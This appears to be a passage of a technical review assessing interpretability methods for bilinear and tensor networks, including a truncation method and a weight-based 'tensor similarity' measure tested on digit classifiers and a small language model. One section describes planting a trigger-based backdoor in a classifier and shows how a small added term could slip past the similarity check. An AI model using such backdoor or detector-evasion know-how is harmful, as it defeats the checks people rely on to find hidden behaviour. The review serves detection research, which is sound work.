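The bound does not limit the loss, and Dooms and colleagues leave bounding the loss to future work. With three layers, the output for an input x can change by as much as ε‖T‖|x|⁸. If x has length 10, |x|⁸ is 100 million.

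The norm can also give a misleading picture of the function. Consider a two-layer network whose first layer outputs x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₁x₃, x₂x₄ and x₁², and whose second layer combines them into

20[(x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) − (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄)] + (x₁²)²

The term in square brackets is zero for every input, so the network computes x₁⁴. But the two products in that term fill different entries of T and account for 100/101 of ‖T‖². ODT therefore ranks x₁² last among the five outputs. Removing x₁² changes T by only 10 percent in norm, but the remaining network outputs zero for every input. Trained networks are unlikely to have so much of their norm in terms that cancel, especially with strong weight decay, but the bound doesn't rule it out.

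### A three-layer classifier

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on the three-layer version of their χ-net for house numbers, which has 256 dimensions between its layers. They trained it with a weight decay of 1.0 and Gaussian noise on the inputs. The network reached 85.4 percent accuracy, compared with 87.3 percent for a ReLU network of the same depth, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls the accuracy equal.

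They could remove about 70 percent of the dimensions without losing any accuracy, and about 90 percent with a small drop. An ordinary singular value decomposition of each core, which ignores the rest of the network, found much less structure. The table compares the effective number of dimensions that the two methods give at each connection.

| Connection | Each core on its own | ODT |
|---|---|---|
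| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Any single core therefore looks complicated, even though the network as a whole uses only a few dimensions. This finding doesn't depend on a theorem about the function, because Dooms and colleagues measured the accuracy of the truncated networks directly. The loss behaved more oddly than the accuracy, dipping after about 90 percent of the dimensions were removed. They are unsure why, but one possibility they mention is that the network has a core of useful patterns and a long tail of accidental ones, and that removing only part of the tail upsets a balance within it.

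Removing dimensions does not always make the network smaller. Apart from biases, each of these layers consists of two 256 × 256 matrices, with about 131,000 weights. If 77 dimensions remain at every connection, a truncated core no longer factors into two such matrices and has about 231,000 distinct entries. The method saves space within the layers only when it removes at least about three quarters of the dimensions. When it removes 90 percent, a core has about 9,000 entries.

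### How much the classifier uses its depth

In a χ-net, multiplying by the constant input gives a linear term. Dooms and colleagues found that these terms make up about 90 percent of the norm of the first two cores, and they conclude that these two layers are almost linear. Only the last layer combines many features with each other.

If the first two layers were exactly linear, the whole network would be equivalent to a single bilinear layer, and one could interpret it using that layer's eigenvectors. Dooms and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of the last core for each digit and traced them back to the pixels as though the earlier layers were linear. The resulting images resemble typical digits.

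The accuracies fit this interpretation. A linear model gets 23 percent of the digits right, one bilinear layer gets 83.8 percent and three layers get 85.4 percent, so almost all of the improvement over the linear model comes from multiplying features once. The experiment shows that ODT can detect when a deep network behaves like a shallow one, but it is a weak test of whether ODT can help interpret a network whose accuracy depends on its depth.

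The first two layers may be less linear than their norms suggest. For example, a core that computes 4.2x + x² has 90 percent of its squared norm in the constant interaction. The linear term is about four times as large as the quadratic term at x = 1, but at x = 10 the linear term is 42 and the quadratic term is 100. One could settle the matter by deleting all the other interactions from the first two cores and measuring the accuracy again.

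Having few dimensions also doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Dooms and colleagues examined how the network classified an image of a 3 that resembled a 9. The feature with the strongest positive effect was for the digit 9. The network still chose 3, by a small margin, because many weak negative features together lowered the score for 9. Someone who looked only at the top few features would have expected the network to choose 9.

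They expect deeper models to be harder to interpret because features may interact across several layers. A researcher who co-wrote the work on tensor similarity has since described a related difficulty. Although ODT leaves fewer dimensions, nearly every remaining dimension in one layer depends on nearly every one in the layer before. Rotating the dimensions could make these connections sparser, but only to a limited extent, because ODT produces perpendicular directions.

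### Measuring the similarity of two functions

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose *tensor similarity*, a measure that compares the polynomials two networks compute to tell whether the networks are the same function. Comparing the weight matrices entry by entry can't establish this, because reordering the hidden units changes the matrices but not the function. Comparing outputs on a data set avoids that problem but misses any differences that don't appear on those inputs.

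For a single bilinear layer with one output, let S and S′ be the interaction matrices of the two networks. If x has independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ is the number of ways to divide the four indices into two pairs of equal indices. There are three ways to pair four indices, so the average product of the outputs has three terms, two of which are the same:

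average of (xᵀSx)(xᵀS′x) = 2 tr(SS′) + tr(S) tr(S′)

The right side contains only weights. Evaluating it for S with itself and for S′ with itself, then dividing the original value by the square root of the product of these two values, gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. For x₁² and x₂², the right side is 1 and each of the two values under the root is 3, so the similarity is ⅓. With several outputs, one sums the right side over all outputs before dividing, and does the same for the values under the root.

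The same method works for polynomials of any degree n. Each way of pairing the 2n indices of the two coefficient arrays contributes a sum of products of coefficients. A pair may contain two indices from the same array, as in tr(S), or one from each, as in tr(SS′).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a cosine similarity equals 1 only if the two arrays are positive multiples of each other. For a single layer with symmetric interaction matrices, each function has exactly one array, so the similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. This also holds without the trace term. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the central guarantee of their method. It also covers layers whose weights are not identifiable, because it does not require the function to determine the hidden units.

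### The recursion for deep networks

For a stack of layers, the arrays are too large to write out, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work through the two networks one layer at a time. They start with the identity matrix as G. For each bilinear layer, with matrices D, L and R in one network and D′, L′ and R′ in the other, they replace G with

D[(LGL′ᵀ) ⊙ (RGR′ᵀ) + (LGR′ᵀ) ⊙ (RGL′ᵀ)]D′ᵀ

The entry of G in row i and column j compares output i of one network's current layer with output j of the other's. Computing G for the next layer requires only the current G and the next layer's weights in both networks. After the last layer, the trace of G is the inner product of the two networks. With 512 inputs and outputs and 2,048 hidden units, each layer takes about 12 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second.

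The two terms in the formula correspond to the two ways of matching L and R with L′ and R′. They symmetrise only within each layer, since symmetrising the network as a whole would require the full array. The recursion therefore includes only some of the pairings in the exact Gaussian average:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Pairings in the Gaussian average | Pairings in the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
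| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 105 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,027,025 | 128 |

For one layer, the missing pairing is the term tr(S) tr(S′), which is easy to add. There is no such simple correction for two layers, because the exact average depends on the fourth moments of the first layer's outputs, while G contains only one number for each pair of outputs.

### What the guarantee covers in a deep network

At any depth, if the recursion gives a similarity of exactly 1, the two networks still compute proportional functions, because their symmetrised layers represent proportional arrays. But two networks that compute the same function can have a similarity of 0. For example, one network can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ from x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and another can compute it from x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. No first-layer output of one overlaps with a first-layer output of the other, so G is zero after the first step and the final similarity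 is 0.

In their appendix, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues limit the one-to-one match between arrays and polynomials to single layers. A few paragraphs later, they write that symmetrising layer by layer also produces such a match, but the example contradicts this for two layers.

Values slightly below 1 are also hard to interpret. The earlier network with the square bracket that is always zero computes x₁⁴, and a copy in which x₂² replaces x₁² computes x₂⁴. The recursion gives them a similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, because the zero bracket dominates both arrays. On Gaussian inputs, the similarity of the two functions is 9/105, or about 0.09.

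The two counterexamples show that the efficient version is not always a close approximation. A co-author described it in a 2026 post as "a very tight approximation", which may be true of the networks they studied. Successive checkpoints of one training run, for example, probably split the computation between their layers in similar ways, so the missing pairings might matter little. The risk of a poor approximation is greatest for networks that were trained separately or have different architectures.

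### Tests on networks with one layer

Most of the experiments use networks with a single bilinear layer, where this problem does not arise. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on the house-number digits 0 to 4, then added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time. They continued with all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9s from the training data until the network forgot them, and finally put them back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. After the network forgot the 9s, the part of the tensor for that digit was nearly the same as before the network had learned them. Comparisons of the outputs or the weight matrices showed this pattern only weakly.

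They also trained a second network with a different random seed, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten, and subtracted its earlier tensor from its later one. The difference represents what that network gained by learning the digit 9. The similarity between this difference and the first network rose and fell as the first network learned, forgot and relearned the digit. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of checkpoints from one run, because the hidden units of two separately trained networks do not correspond.

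In another experiment, a single bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. It first memorised the training pairs and only later learned to add pairs it had not seen, a delayed transition known as grokking. Tensor similarity kept changing after accuracy on the unseen pairs had jumped to 100 percent. The layer was still changing which frequencies it used to represent the numbers, and the set of frequencies settled only near the end of training.

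The most practical test concerned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued to train a digit classifier on data in which 10 percent of the images had a small black diamond added and were labelled as 9. The trigger then worked 96 percent of the time, and test accuracy on clean images was 81 percent. To measure how clearly each method separates the checkpoints before and after this training, they used Δ, the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

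| Measure | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detects the change without any images, while the outputs on clean images hardly reveal it. Its advantage over comparing the weight matrices directly is smaller. Obtaining the value of 0.43 requires knowing which digit to examine, although one could compute the same measure for all ten digits and look for the largest change. There was also a change for the digit 4, perhaps because a 4 looks like a 9.

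The test does not show that the method can find a backdoor in a finished model. It requires a checkpoint from before the attack, which someone who downloads a model may not have. Harmless further training also changes the function, so one would need to know how large Δ is after further training on clean images alone.

A low-dimensional trigger can also be too small a part of the tensor to noticeably change an overall similarity score. Suppose the squared entries of an interaction matrix add up to 100, and an attacker adds (v·x)², where v has length one and the original network does not respond to v. Without the trace term, the similarity between the old and new functions is 0.995, but the added term raises the output by 100 on an input with v·x = 10. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues mention ruling out backdoors as a reason to want a data-independent measure. Only a similarity of exactly 1 would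 rule out a backdoor, and two separately trained networks will almost never reach it.

### A small language model

The one test on a deeper network used the language model with two layers of bilinear attention. It has about 2.9 million parameters, of which 2.1 million are in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it for five hours on one graphics processor, using about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and saved 101 checkpoints.

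They compared every pair of checkpoints with five measures. According to tensor similarity, training went through several phases with sharp transitions between them. The existing measures distinguished only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. A separate score, based on how well the model predicts common short sequences of tokens, kept changing for most of training, which suggests the later phases are real.

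Unlike the experiments with digits, this one has no known change for the measures to detect. The co-author acknowledges in the post that they did not investigate what the phases correspond to. Because the model has two layers, part of the difference between checkpoints could come from changes to the array that don't affect the function.

One of the other measures was the similarity of the model's outputs on random Gaussian inputs. If tensor similarity closely approximated this measure, the two should show the same phases. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that existing measures in general blur everything after the earliest checkpoints. If this includes the Gaussian measure, the approximation was not close for this model. The model's final rescaling step, which the tensor leaves out, could also explain some of the difference.

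### Gaussian inputs and real text

A reader of the post raised a more basic objection. A language model can receive far more random strings than meaningful texts, so a measure that treats all inputs alike will mostly reflect how two models differ on nonsense. The co-author replied that he considers this a feature, because unusual inputs are the ones that matter to someone looking for backdoors. He added that one can replace the Gaussian inputs with inputs that match the covariance of a chosen data set.

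This replacement only requires starting the recursion with the covariance matrix instead of the identity. But it makes the measure depend on data again, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues wanted to avoid. A covariance matrix also captures very little of what distinguishes text from other inputs. In their model, each position in a text contains one of 4,096 token vectors, and a Gaussian vector almost never equals any of them. Two models could therefore differ on Gaussian inputs and still agree on every possible string.

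Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the choice of inputs matters by training one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawn from nine distributions. For each distribution, they compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on the training data. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions, including one with correlated entries, but fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so the networks learned never to choose it, and many of their weights had no effect on the answer.

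This exception is probably the closest of the nine to a language model, whose activations vary very little in many directions. Tensor similarity with Gaussian inputs counts the coefficients for those directions as much as those for any other direction. A test with four inputs and one layer can't show how large this effect is in a transformer.

### From measuring differences to explaining them

Tensor similarity can show that two networks differ and which outputs the difference affects, but it does not explain what changed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations are more thorough for detecting changes than for attributing them to parts of the model. As a next step, they propose comparing individual paths through a deep network, including those through bilinear MLPs.

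Reading the weights directly has worked in very simple cases. In 2026 Riggs trained a two-layer attention model on an artificial language whose rules he had written himself. One rule made "sees" follow "alice" 70 percent of the time. He could see such word-pair frequencies in the product of the model's input and output matrices. In the attention weights, he also found four rules that link words further apart, although two appeared with the wrong sign because a negative attention weight multiplied a negative output to give a positive effect. He knew which rules to look for, but nobody knows this for a model trained on ordinary text.

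In September 2026, Riggs said he was extremely pessimistic about his own progress. He was trying to work out how tensor networks perform one language task and several toy algorithmic tasks, and still found this very hard despite the advantages of the algebra. He regards these networks as the easy case, so he thinks a researcher who cannot explain a behaviour in them has probably misunderstood something basic about it. He was not prepared to present tensor transformers as a safe alternative to ordinary ones because he could not yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small.
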